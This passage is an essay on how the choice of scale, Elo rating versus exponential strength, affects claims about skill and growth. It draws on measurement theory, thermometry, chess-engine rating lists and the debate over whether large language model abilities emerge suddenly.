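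In *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, Suppes gives two number systems that show why: the whole numbers with addition and the powers of two with multiplication.

| Whole numbers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Adding 2 and 3 in the top row gives 5. Multiplying the numbers below them, 4 and 8, gives 32, which is the number below 5. Every sum in the top row matches a product in the bottom row, so the two systems have the same structure. We could therefore label a rod of 2 centimetres "4" and a rod of 3 centimetres "8", and find the length of the two rods end to end by multiplying. This would be inconvenient, but the measurements would still be correct. Ratings and strengths are related in the same way, except that adding 400 points to a rating corresponds to multiplying the strength by ten.

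The philosopher Brian Ellis (1966), in *Basic Concepts of Measurement*, kept addition but changed how the rods are combined. We normally lay two rods in a straight line and add their lengths, but we could instead join them at right angles and measure between the free ends. By Pythagoras's theorem, rods of 3 and 4 inches then combine to make 5 inches. For the numbers to add up under this rule, we have to label each rod with the square of its length in inches, because 9 plus 16 is 25. The new scale keeps the rods in the same order, but a rod that is twice as long as another in inches is four times as long on the new scale.

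Ellis held that only convenience and simplicity keep us from measuring length like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, he identified a quantity by the order it puts things in, so two procedures that always produce the same order measure the same quantity. By that standard, Elo and ExpElo measure the same skill, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Even some realists about measurement partly agree with him. Chris Swoyer and Joel Michell both accept that many different structures on the numbers satisfy the rules of addition, and that choosing among them is arbitrary.

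*Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement*, a dissertation written against Ellis, replies that each quantity can have only one way of combining, because on certain theories of measurement the way of combining is the only conclusive sign of which quantity we are measuring. On this view, if we combine rods at right angles instead of in a straight line, we are measuring a different quantity from length, one that ranks rods in the same order.

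Whichever of them is right, choosing a convenient scale is easier for length than for chess skill. Builders can add up the boards in a floor and drivers can add up the stages of a journey using ordinary lengths, and hardly anyone has a use for Ellis's squares. In chess, each scale is convenient for a different purpose. Subtracting ratings is easier than dividing strengths, but we can talk about percentage growth only if we use strengths.

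### How temperature got its scale

Temperature is a closer parallel to skill than length is, because neither temperatures nor skills can be laid end to end. If we combine two cups of water at 30 degrees, the result is still at 30 degrees. Yet physicists now speak of one temperature being twice another. Skow (2011), in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, asks what justifies this, drawing partly on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry.

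Early mercury and alcohol thermometers marked different temperature intervals as equal, so at most one kind could be right. Johann Lambert, an eighteenth-century scientist, wrote that "one hesitates" over whether degrees of heat are proportional to the expansion of the fluid. As Skow points out, nobody could settle the question by examining the thermometers more closely.

A theory of what temperature is could have settled the question. The caloric theory wrongly held that heat was a fluid. In a simplified version, a body's temperature was the density of the fluid inside it, so a body with twice the density would have been exactly twice as hot.

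William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that didn't depend on mercury, alcohol or any other substance, so he based it on heat engines. An engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest to something colder. Every perfectly efficient engine running between the same two temperatures gives off the same share of its heat, whatever it is made of, so Thomson could define the ratio of the two temperatures as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given off. If a perfect engine takes in 100 units of heat and gives off 50, the hot side is at twice the temperature of the cold side, as with 600 and 300 kelvins.

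This was Thomson's second attempt. In 1848 he had proposed a scale on which a unit of heat would yield the same amount of work for every degree it dropped. In modern theory, that scale is the logarithm of the Kelvin scale. A perfect engine turns half its heat into work whether it runs between 600 and 300 kelvins or between 300 and 150, so these are equal steps on the 1848 scale. Thomson's two scales are related as Elo and ExpElo are. A perfect engine's efficiency depends on the difference between two temperatures on the first scale and on their ratio on the second, just as an expected score depends on the difference between two ratings or the ratio of two strengths.

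The second scale became standard, but Skow argues that the theory of heat engines gave only weak reasons to think the scale's ratios are real. Thomson had defined them as ratios of energies, but the same physics works with other numbers. For example, we could replace each Kelvin temperature T by −1/T. The hotter of two things would still get the higher number. On the Kelvin scale, the step from 300 to 600 is three times the step from 200 to 300, but on the new scale the two steps are equal. To calculate a change in entropy, a central quantity in the theory, physicists divide heat by the Kelvin temperature. With the new numbers they would multiply and reverse the sign, which Skow considers no less natural than dividing.

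The ideal gas law can't show that kelvins are the right units for temperature either. Under the law, a gas kept at constant pressure doubles in volume when its temperature in kelvins doubles, but the law is that simple only because it uses kelvins. The same objection applies to chess. Elo's formula is simple when we subtract ratings, and the Bradley–Terry formula is simple when we divide strengths. Each is simple because it is written for its own scale, so its simplicity can't show that the scale is the right one.

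For Skow, the only strong justification came later, from statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. The theory identifies temperature with the rate at which a body's energy rises as its entropy rises. Physicists already had units for energy and entropy, and these gave temperature real ratios. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of ways a body's particles can be arranged. Physicists use the logarithm because it adds when two separate bodies are considered together, whereas the number of arrangements multiplies. They too had to choose between a quantity and its logarithm, but they could base the choice on how they wanted the measure to behave when two bodies were combined.

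### What would a theory of skill look like?

Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, puts the decisive change much earlier. A thermoscope shows only which of two things is hotter. Sherry argues that Joseph Black's work around 1760 first allowed people to distinguish a thermoscope from a true thermometer. Black, a Scottish chemist, separated the amount of heat in a body from its temperature. Sherry thinks that psychologists who want to know whether mental attributes are quantities should learn from this history instead of from the axioms of measurement theory.

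Sherry and Skow disagree about when temperature gained meaningful units, but in both accounts scientists had to connect the readings to something other than more readings. Chess ratings would need a similar connection, perhaps to the quality of individual moves. *Sliding Scale Problems* (2018) tries to connect them to the value of a pawn. It uses more than 100,000 moves from games in which both players were rated within 10 points of 2000, and fits a curve relating a player's advantage on the board to the points they went on to score. At this level, being one pawn ahead is worth about as much as being rated 150 points higher, since either gives an expected score of about 70%.

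The number of rating points a pawn is worth changes with the level of play, partly because weaker players throw away more winning positions. If it were 150 points at every level, players would have an independent reason to treat equal rating gaps as equal steps in skill. Instead, equal steps in rating are unequal when measured in pawns, much as equal steps on a mercury thermometer are unequal on an alcohol one. Nobody has a theory of chess that explains which scale, if either, measures skill in equal steps.

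## Do the results of contests determine a scale?

Without a theory of what makes someone good at chess, a rating scale must be based on results alone. Results can determine a scale, apart from its zero and unit, only if two conditions hold. The results must be transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. And a single curve must convert rating differences into expected scores for every pair of players. If a 100-point lead meant an expected score of 64% for one pair and 80% for another, a difference in rating would have no definite meaning.

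When both conditions hold and the curve is logistic, Elo's update rule brings a player's rating, averaged over a long run of games, close to the true one. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) proves this for a version of the system that caps very high and very low ratings. Two works of mathematical psychology from around 1960 show what else must be true for results to fit together in this way.

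### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published his choice axiom in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). It assumes that when someone picks one option from several, the other options don't affect the ratio between the chances of picking any two. Suppose a diner choosing between soup and salad picks soup twice as often. If the restaurant adds pie, the diner may order each less often, but under the axiom will still order soup twice as often as salad.

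The Bradley–Terry model follows from this. Suppose the diner picks soup 60% of the time, salad 30% and pie 10% when all three dishes are on the menu. By the axiom, when only two dishes are offered, the odds are 60:30, or 2:1, for soup against salad, 3:1 for salad against pie, and 6:1 for soup against pie. The first two odds multiply to give the third because all three come from the same shares. The shares can therefore serve as strengths.

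The axiom often fails when two options are close substitutes. Suppose a commuter drives to work half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the city adds a blue bus on the same route, the axiom predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. Most people would keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

A chess game has two players, so the only relevant consequence of Luce's axiom is the one for pairs, that odds multiply. They would multiply if a game worked like a choice between options that don't interfere with one another, but the axiom doesn't show that chess works that way.

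### Equal steps without a curve

In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method called additive conjoint measurement, which uses only the order of the results. To apply it to chess, imagine a table with a row for each player, a column for each opponent and an expected score in each cell. The method finds equal steps by trading differences between players against differences between opponents:

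1. Choose two opponents, X and a stronger one, Y. The gap between them is the unit.
2. Find a player who scores 50% against X, and a better one who scores 50% against Y. The second player's extra skill exactly offsets Y's extra skill, so the second player is one unit above the first.
3. See how the second player does against X. If the score is 67%, find a third player who scores 67% against Y. The third player is one unit above the second.

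If the third player scores 80% against X, three equally spaced players score 50%, 67% and 80% against the same opponent. These figures fit the logistic curve, which follows from the table and did not have to be assumed.

Luce and Tukey proved that the method yields an interval scale if the table meets certain conditions. A player who does better than another against one opponent must do better against all of them. The steps that one pair of opponents marks out must match those from any other pair. There must always be a player at the level the next step requires, and enough steps, however small, must cover any gap. Federations have a limited number of players and can only estimate their expected scores, so even good data would fix the steps only roughly.

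Neither the game records nor the theorem can settle the choice between Elo and ExpElo, but we can use the theorem to test whether results support equal steps at all.

### Results that don't fit on one line

Suppose that among three chess programs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each program in every game. Adding an identical copy of C gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to, so B's rating ends up about 88 points above A's, although A still beats B 75% of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists this sensitivity to copies among the drawbacks of Elo.

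Elo can fail even when players don't beat each other in a circle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players, A, B and C. A narrowly beats both B and C, and B easily beats C. Suppose A scores 55% against each of the others and B scores 95% against C. The order is clear, but Elo requires A's odds against C to equal A's odds against B times B's odds against C, and here they don't. The table shows where Elo ratings would settle, with C at zero, depending on who plays whom.

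| Games played | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 546 | 512 | 0 |
| A–B and A–C only | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| A–C and B–C only | 35 | 512 | 0 |
| All three pairs equally often | 155 | 231 | 0 |

A's lead over C ranges from 35 to 546 points across the four cases, and in two of them B is rated above A even though A beats B. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that something similar happens whenever the log-odds don't add up. Any fixed schedule that connects all the players still leads to one set of ratings, but different schedules can lead to different sets.

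Elo can misrank players even when none has an odd weakness like A's against C, whom B beats easily. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) constructs an example with five players in which a better player always does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. When only four of the ten possible pairings are played, the third-best player is rated more than 600 points above the second-best.

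Bertrand and his co-authors deal with the problem by giving each player a second number, called consistency, in addition to a strength on a scale like Elo's, where differences matter. The log-odds of a win are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistency. The same difference in strength therefore affects the odds more when both players are consistent than when both are erratic, so no single curve converts differences in strength into odds for every pair.

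How closely real games fit a single ranking of players depends on the game and the level of play. Bertrand and colleagues examined 4.7 million online chess games between players rated at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, they found chess fully transitive. The computer game StarCraft II was less transitive, even for pairs who had met more than 200 times. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed more than a billion games by players of all levels. They found the most circles at ratings from 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and fewer towards the top and bottom. The two chess findings are compatible because Bertrand and colleagues excluded players rated below 2200.

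### Does the model fit real games?

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including 11.6 million online chess games, 190,000 tennis matches and 1.5 million votes comparing AI models on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For most of the sets, they split the games in half at random and fitted ratings to the first half. They then fitted the model to the second half twice, once in the usual way and once with both players' first-half ratings as extra information. If only the difference between two ratings mattered, the extra information would be useless. For the AI models and the card game Hearthstone, they used a different kind of extra information that could reveal cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

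The extra information helped in all eight sets, so they rejected the model every time. The probability of such a result by chance was below one in ten billion for chess and about one in a thousand for the AI models. But a test on millions of games will detect even a tiny error in the curve. The test also assumes that nobody's skill changes, so players who improved could account for part of the misfit.

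The size of the error matters more, and we can judge it from predictions. Tang and colleagues scored several systems on how well they predicted each next game. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50–50 for every game would score 0.693.

| Results | Elo | Several numbers per player | Separate record for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
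| Chess | 0.639 | 0.639 | not tested |
| AI models | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo did as well as the more flexible systems, or better, on every dataset except Hearthstone, where the "players" were 27 types of card deck with thousands of games each. Elo did well mainly because data were scarce. The average StarCraft player had only 39 games, too few to estimate several numbers reliably. In datasets with more than about a thousand games per player, the flexible systems usually predicted better.

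Elo's good predictions are weaker evidence for its scale than they seem. It succeeds partly because there is too little data to support a better model. Chess sites also mostly pair people of similar strength, so accurate predictions there are little evidence that the scale works for players 1,500 points apart.

### Combining several ratings

Most strong chess players have separate ratings for slow (classical), rapid and blitz games. In *Aggregating Elo Ratings*, Seven (2026) proves that only one rule for combining them into a single Elo rating meets three requirements. The rule is to convert each rating to a strength, average the strengths and convert the result back to a rating. The first requirement is that if all of a player's ratings are equal, the combined rating must equal them. The second is that combining two ratings first and adding the third later must give the same answer as combining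 all three at once. The third is that when two ratings count equally, an extra point on each must affect the result in proportion to the corresponding strengths, so that a point on a rating of 2800 counts ten times as much as a point on 2400.

The third requirement already assumes that strength is the scale for averaging, so this argument does not prove that it is the right one. Seven describes the requirement as a "local scale-selection condition". A plain average of the ratings meets the other two requirements, and so does a family of averages between it and the average of strengths.

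Averaging strengths instead of ratings can change who comes out ahead. In Seven's figures for April 2026, Daniil Dubov has ratings of 2654, 2687 and 2792, and Nihal Sarin has 2723, 2689 and 2723. Nihal Sarin leads by less than a point when ratings are averaged, but Dubov leads by 9 points, 2721 to 2712, when strengths are averaged, because that average gives more weight to a player's best format.

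Seven also shows how a mixture of contests can produce a circle even if the Elo model holds perfectly in each one. Suppose three players have these ratings in three formats:

| Player | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2800 | 2400 | 2000 |
| Y | 2400 | 2000 | 2800 |
| Z | 2000 | 2800 | 2400 |

X is 400 points ahead of Y in two formats and 800 behind in the third. If the format is picked at random before each game, X scores 61% against Y. The same calculation gives Y 61% against Z, and Z 61% against X. No single set of ratings can fit these results. There is therefore less reason to expect a single scale when a contest draws on several skills than when it draws on one.

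### The unit depends on the contest

Even when the model fits the results perfectly, the size of the gap between two players depends on the kind of contest. If there are no draws, a player with a 100-point lead wins 64% of single games. In a best-of-nine match, which goes to the first player to win five games, the same player wins about 81% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 250 points on the logistic curve. A federation that rated only matches would therefore put the two players about 250 points apart, even though their skill was the same as before.

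A best-of-nine match separates slightly different players more sharply than a single game does, but it doesn't stretch every gap by the same factor. A 100-point lead in single games is equivalent to about 250 points in matches. A 200-point lead, which wins 76% of games and 96% of matches, is equivalent to about 540, more than twice as much. So if odds multiply along a chain of players in single games, they can't also multiply exactly in matches, and the logistic curve can be right for only one of the two.

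Equal rating steps stay equal when single games are replaced by matches, but the odds, and therefore the ratios of strength, change. Two pairs of players with the same chances in a game also have the same chances in a match, and the pair with the bigger favourite in games also has the bigger favourite in matches. Conjoint measurement uses only comparisons like these, so it would find the same steps from matches as from games. This is a better reason to prefer ratings to ratios of strength than the rating's history in chess. However, the argument covers only longer or shorter series of the same game. Switching from slow chess to blitz could change which of two gaps is larger.

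### Draws and chosen openings

Draws make rating gaps smaller. In tests by Schröder, reported in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the program Stockfish 18 played 3,000 fast games against a version of Reckless, another leading program. Stockfish won 579, lost 307 and drew 2,114, for a score of 54.5%, or a lead of about 32 points. If the testers had counted only decisive games, the lead would have been 110 points. If 95% of the games had been drawn, with the same ratio of wins to losses in the rest, the lead would have been about 5 points.

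Testers can influence the number of draws by choosing the opening positions. Many choose positions that favour one side and have the programs play each position twice, once with each colour. The *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025) covers 243,600 games between programs, of which White won 29.4% and Black 6.0%. White's advantage is much larger than in human chess, which suggests that the openings favoured White. Even so, 64.5% of the games were drawn. More lopsided openings would mean fewer draws and, up to a point, larger rating gaps between the same programs. If the openings were so lopsided that one side always won, the programs would share the points equally and the gaps would disappear.

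At the top, the game limits the scale. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues that a strong enough player can therefore always draw, and estimates that this happens at a rating of about 4000. The argument is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't establish that the ceiling is at 4000 or any other number.

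### Felten's forecast

Felten tried to calculate the ceiling in his CITP post. He imagined a player called Alice who makes a mistake on 1% of her moves, in games of 50 moves. That is one mistake every two games on average, so he assumed that she plays half her games perfectly. If she plays against God, who never errs, she splits the points in those games and at worst loses all the others. She therefore scores at least 25%, which puts God no more than about 200 points above her. (Felten was simplifying. At that error rate, Alice would get through about 60% of her games without a mistake, for a score of at least 30% and a gap of about 145 points.)

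Felten put the rating of perfect play at around 3600, based on Kenneth Regan's research on how often programs err. He rated Stockfish at about 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. At 50 points a year, that left only a couple more years of growth, so he expected progress to "flatline within a few years". It would flatline on both the Elo and ExpElo scales, because taking exponentials doesn't remove a ceiling.

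In University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan now puts perfect play somewhere between 3500 and 4000. He thinks it plausible that the best programs could score at least 25% against any opponent, provided they vary their play enough to avoid prepared traps. If Stockfish 17 can do this, nobody can be rated above the 3800s. He also extrapolated trends in human play to perfection, with very different results. Perfect agreement with a program's preferred moves corresponded to a rating above 5000, but an average error of zero corresponded to only 3193 in data from late 2024. The program he uses to judge the moves plays at a strength of only about 3100 to 3200, so his data can't distinguish levels far above that.

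Perfect play may not have a single rating. A player that never makes a mistake never loses a drawn position, but it may not win many games against weaker opponents. One perfect player might choose quiet moves that keep the draw, while another sets problems that weaker opponents fail to solve. The two would draw with each other but get different ratings from their games against everyone else.

By 2026, several lists had programs above 3600. In *CEGT*, Schüle (2026) gives Stockfish 18 on one processor a February rating of 3612, plus or minus 11 points. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) gives the same program 3829 on the list for Chess324 and 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, two variants with shuffled starting positions. Each list has its own zero, so the 264-point difference doesn't mean that Stockfish is better at one variant than the other.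 The gaps between programs differ much less across the two lists. Stockfish 18 is 95 points above an older program, Dragon 3.3, on both. Because the lists have different zeros, a rating above 3600 on one of them can't refute Felten's ceiling.

The speed of progress is easier to check, because old and new versions of a program can play each other. In Schröder's tests, Stockfish 18 scored 62.9% in 3,000 games against Stockfish 15, which came out in 2022. That is a gain of about 92 points in roughly four years, or 23 points a year, a little under half the rate Felten found for earlier decades. Growth on the Elo scale has slowed, as he expected, but it had not stopped eight years after his forecast. But these were fast games, in which even the best programs make more mistakes. In slow games from the normal starting position, there would be more draws, and the same improvement would probably add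 fewer points.

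## How does the choice of scale change a claim about growth?

On an Elo chart, Stockfish's recent gains of about 23 points a year look like a slowdown. But a gain of 23 points multiplies a program's strength by 1.14, and 14% annual growth curves upwards when strength is plotted on a linear axis. If the gains came evenly, a chart of only the last four years would show steady progress in Elo but accelerating progress in strength. Some claims about growth depend on the scale in this way and others don't, and a little calculus can show which do.

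### One player on four scales

A player who starts at 2000 and gains 50 rating points every year reaches 2400 after eight years. The table shows this player's rating, value on the strength scale (starting from 1), and expected score against two opponents whose ratings never change.

| Year | Rating | Strength | Score against a 2200 player | Score against a 2000 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1.00 | 24% | 50% |
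| 2 | 2100 | 1.78 | 36% | 64% |
| 4 | 2200 | 3.16 | 50% | 76% |
| 6 | 2300 | 5.62 | 64% | 85% |
| 8 | 2400 | 10.00 | 76% | 91% |

The rating rises in a straight line. Strength grows tenfold, doubling about every 2.4 years, and more than half of the increase comes in the last three years. The score against the 2200 player follows an S-curve, rising fastest when the two players are level. The curve is nearly straight over this range, but if the player had climbed at the same pace from 1600 to 2800, the first year would have added one percentage point and each of the middle years about seven. Against the 2000 player, progress slows from the start, with gains of 14, 12, 9 and 6 percentage points over successive two-year periods.

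The chain rule explains the differences. Let x be the rating at time t, and let f be the rule that converts ratings to another scale, so that the new number is y = f(x). Then

dy/dt = f′(x) × dx/dt

d²y/dt² = f″(x) × (dx/dt)² + f′(x) × d²x/dt²

The term f′(x) is the number of new units per rating point at level x. It is positive for all the scales here, so a player who improves on one scale improves on all of them. The term f″(x) is the rate at which f′(x) changes with level. When a rating rises at a constant rate, d²x/dt² is zero, but the curve on the new scale still bends wherever f″(x) is not zero. On the strength scale f″(x) is positive, because each rating point adds more strength at higher ratings.

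Progress can slow on one scale while it speeds up on another. Suppose a player gains 60, 50 and then 40 rating points over three years. The player's strength rises from 1 to 1.41, 1.88 and then 2.37, so the yearly gains in strength grow from 0.41 to 0.47 to 0.49.

We can turn any record that keeps rising into a straight line by relabeling each level with the date when the player reached it. The record then rises by exactly one unit a year. If we use the exponentials of those dates as labels instead, the same record grows exponentially, and if we use their square roots, its growth slows down.

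### What stays the same

The next table puts five questions about the player to three of the scales.

| Question | Rating | Strength | Score against a 2000 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the player overtake a rival who stays at 2200? | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| How long would someone gaining 100 points a year take to get from 2000 to 2400? | Half as long | Half as long | Half as long |
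| When is the player halfway from 2000 to 2400? | Year 4 | Year 5.9 | Year 3 |
| Which is the bigger gain, 2000 to 2050 or 2400 to 2440? | 2000 to 2050 | 2400 to 2440 | 2000 to 2050 |
| Is progress speeding up? | No, it is steady | Yes | No, it is slowing |

The date when one player overtakes another depends only on which of them is stronger, so it is the same on every scale. A lead measured in time is also the same on every scale. If a rival reaches 2400 three years after this player, the rival is three years behind at that level, whatever number we give the level.

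Switching from rating points to strength doesn't change the ratio between two competitors' growth rates if they are compared at the same level. At a rating of 2200, someone gaining 50 points a year gains 0.9 units of strength a year, and someone gaining 100 points gains 1.8, because a point corresponds to the same amount of strength for both. At higher ratings, a point corresponds to more strength, so comparisons between competitors at different levels depend on the scale. The step from 2400 to 2440 is smaller than the step from 2000 to 2050 in rating points, but nearly eight times as large in strength.

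For the same reason, a sudden change of pace also appears on other scales, although a gradual one may not. If a player's yearly gain doubles overnight at 2200, it doubles on any scale whose exchange rate is smooth at that point. A decade of gradual acceleration, by contrast, may come from the choice of scale rather than from the player. When results are noisy, it is often impossible to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

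How many years a jump puts something ahead of the trend depends on the scale, because the expected date comes from extending a past trend on that scale. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a collection of 21 case studies of technologies that may have leapt forward, measures a leap by how many years early it came and counts leaps of 10 to 100 years as moderate. Suppose our player jumps overnight from 2200 to 2400 at the end of year 4. On the rating scale, the player is four years early. On the strength scale, the player had gained 2.16 units in four years and now gains 6.84 more, which is nearly 13 years of progress at the earlier average pace. The jump would therefore count as a moderate discontinuity only on the strength scale.

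### Did AI abilities appear suddenly?

This problem was central to a dispute about language models in the early 2020s. Researchers had found that text prediction improved smoothly as models grew, but that some skills seemed to appear all at once. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes one case in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such skills emergent abilities, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. This raised the worry that dangerous skills might also appear without warning.

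*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced much of the suddenness to the choice of metric. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a five-token answer is entirely right with probability p⁵. Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledge that the errors are only approximately independent. Their explanation also requires p to improve smoothly. In the illustration below, the average prediction error per token halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

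| Relative size | Chance that a token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about two right. Someone counting only fully correct answers would see almost no improvement and then a steep climb, although the number of wrong tokens had been falling all along.

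Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric can make abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They gave four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, then scored the same answers in different ways. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with size, but a score based on the number of wrong tokens improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The team also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

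Requiring all five tokens to be right is an order-preserving relabelling of p, so it changes only the shape of the curve. Scoring only whether the model's top option is right loses information. A model can raise its probability for the right answer from 10% to 24% on every question and still get the same score, because another option stays ahead. No relabelling of the scores can recover that improvement.

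The three addition results show that the choice of scale can reverse a claim about growth. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the two smaller models, and by about 64 between the two larger ones. On an Elo-style scale, which is built from the odds of a correct answer, growth slowed from about 1,110 points per tenfold increase to about 590. Neither figure is precise, because there are only three models and one of them scored 1%, but a steeper rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the odds are rising faster.

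Berti and colleagues objected that the smooth metrics also have faults. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, it gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted some accuracies on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks no larger than one from 1% to 10%. This complaint is fair, and it applies to anyone who picks an axis on which a curve looks the way they expected. Many people also need exact answers, for example when they transfer money and every digit of the account number has to be right.

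Later experiments found sudden changes that smoother metrics did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On four of twelve tests, including one of multiple-choice exam questions and one of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. On the two exam tests they rescored, the probability the models gave to the correct answer also stayed flat and then rose. Relabelling the scale can't turn a flat stretch into a rise, but a different measure might show improvement there. One of their measures, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, though Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always reflect a better grasp of the task.

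Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found another source of jumps. They trained hundreds of small models at each size, differing only in their random starting values and the order of their training data, and tested whether the models could add longer numbers than those they had practised on. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned and one that hadn't, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of successful models mostly grew gradually. A researcher who trains one model at each size, as most do, may therefore see a real jump at a size that depends partly on luck.

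The 2023 result applies to many of the original examples, but it doesn't show that every ability improves gradually. In practice, it is useful for checking claims of emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a claim as stronger if it still holds under a different metric.

### Which scale should a forecaster extend?

Changing the scale doesn't change past results, but it does change what a straight line predicts when extended into the future. Suppose a forecaster has only the final year of our player's record, when the rating went from 2350 to 2400 and the strength from 7.5 to 10. A straight line on the rating chart gives a rating of 2375 in the middle of that year, and a straight line on the strength chart gives 2377, which is too close to tell apart from a year of games.

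| Forecast | Straight line on the rating chart | Straight line on the strength chart |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 2450 | 2439 |
| Ten years ahead | 2900 | 2618 |

After ten years the forecasts differ by 282 points, and a player at the higher rating would score about 84% against a player at the lower one. A straight line through the scores against the 2200 player is an even worse forecast, because it passes 100% in a little over four years. According to jacobg.co, a 2008 study in the journal *Obesity* made a similar forecast by extending a straight line until every American was overweight in 2048, and the same line passes 100% by 2060.

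A longer record would separate these two lines, but it can't settle the matter in general. The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why with an invented colour word, "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald examined after that date.

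The same trick works with ratings. A new scale could match the Elo scale up to 2400 and count every two Elo points above that as one unit. Our player's eight years form the same straight line on both scales. Extended for another eight years, the line reaches 2800 on each scale, but 2800 on the new scale is an Elo rating of 3200.

The kink at 2400 makes the new scale look artificial only to someone used to the Elo scale. Someone who had always used the new scale would see the kink in the Elo scale, where each of their units above 2400 becomes two. Goodman made the same point about colours. Defining "grue" in terms of green and blue requires a date, but so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and its opposite, "bleen".

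His own answer was that people should prefer words with a longer record of use in predictions, which he called better entrenched. This defends Felten's appeal to custom better than Felten did. Chess players have used Elo differences to predict results for decades, and nobody has predicted anything with the kinked scale. But they have mostly predicted next month's games from today's ratings, which gives much less support to the assumption that ratings will rise by equal amounts each year.

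The philosopher John Norton thinks the grue riddle depends on ignoring what else we know. In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* (2006), he argues that "green" and "grue" are perfectly symmetrical only in contrived cases, and that other facts ordinarily distinguish them. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he applies the idea to fitting curves. If a signal weakens with distance because something absorbs it along the way, the logarithm of its intensity falls in a straight line with distance. If it weakens only because it spreads out through space, we get a straight line by plotting the logarithm of intensity against the logarithm of distance. If we know what weakens the signal, we know which axes to use and have a reason to expect the line to continue.

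Norton also shows that, without such knowledge, a curve that fits well can extrapolate badly. He generated points along the line y = x, from 0 to 0.9, and replaced x with its arcsine. Straight lines and simple curves still fitted the relabelled points well, but they became inaccurate as soon as he extended them past 0.9.

How useful a straight line is for forecasting therefore depends on why its scale was chosen. If someone relabels each level with the date when a player reached it, the line is straight by construction and carries no information about next year. If someone tries logarithms, square roots and a few other standard scales and keeps the one that gives the straightest line, a close fit over a long period is some evidence that the trend will continue, because the data might not have fit a straight line on any of them. The evidence is stronger if the scale was in use before anyone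 looked at the trend, as Elo's was. Even then, a forecaster needs to know what has been driving the improvement and whether that driver will continue. Growing spending is one possible driver, and AI systems that help to improve themselves would be another.

### Have straight lines stayed straight?

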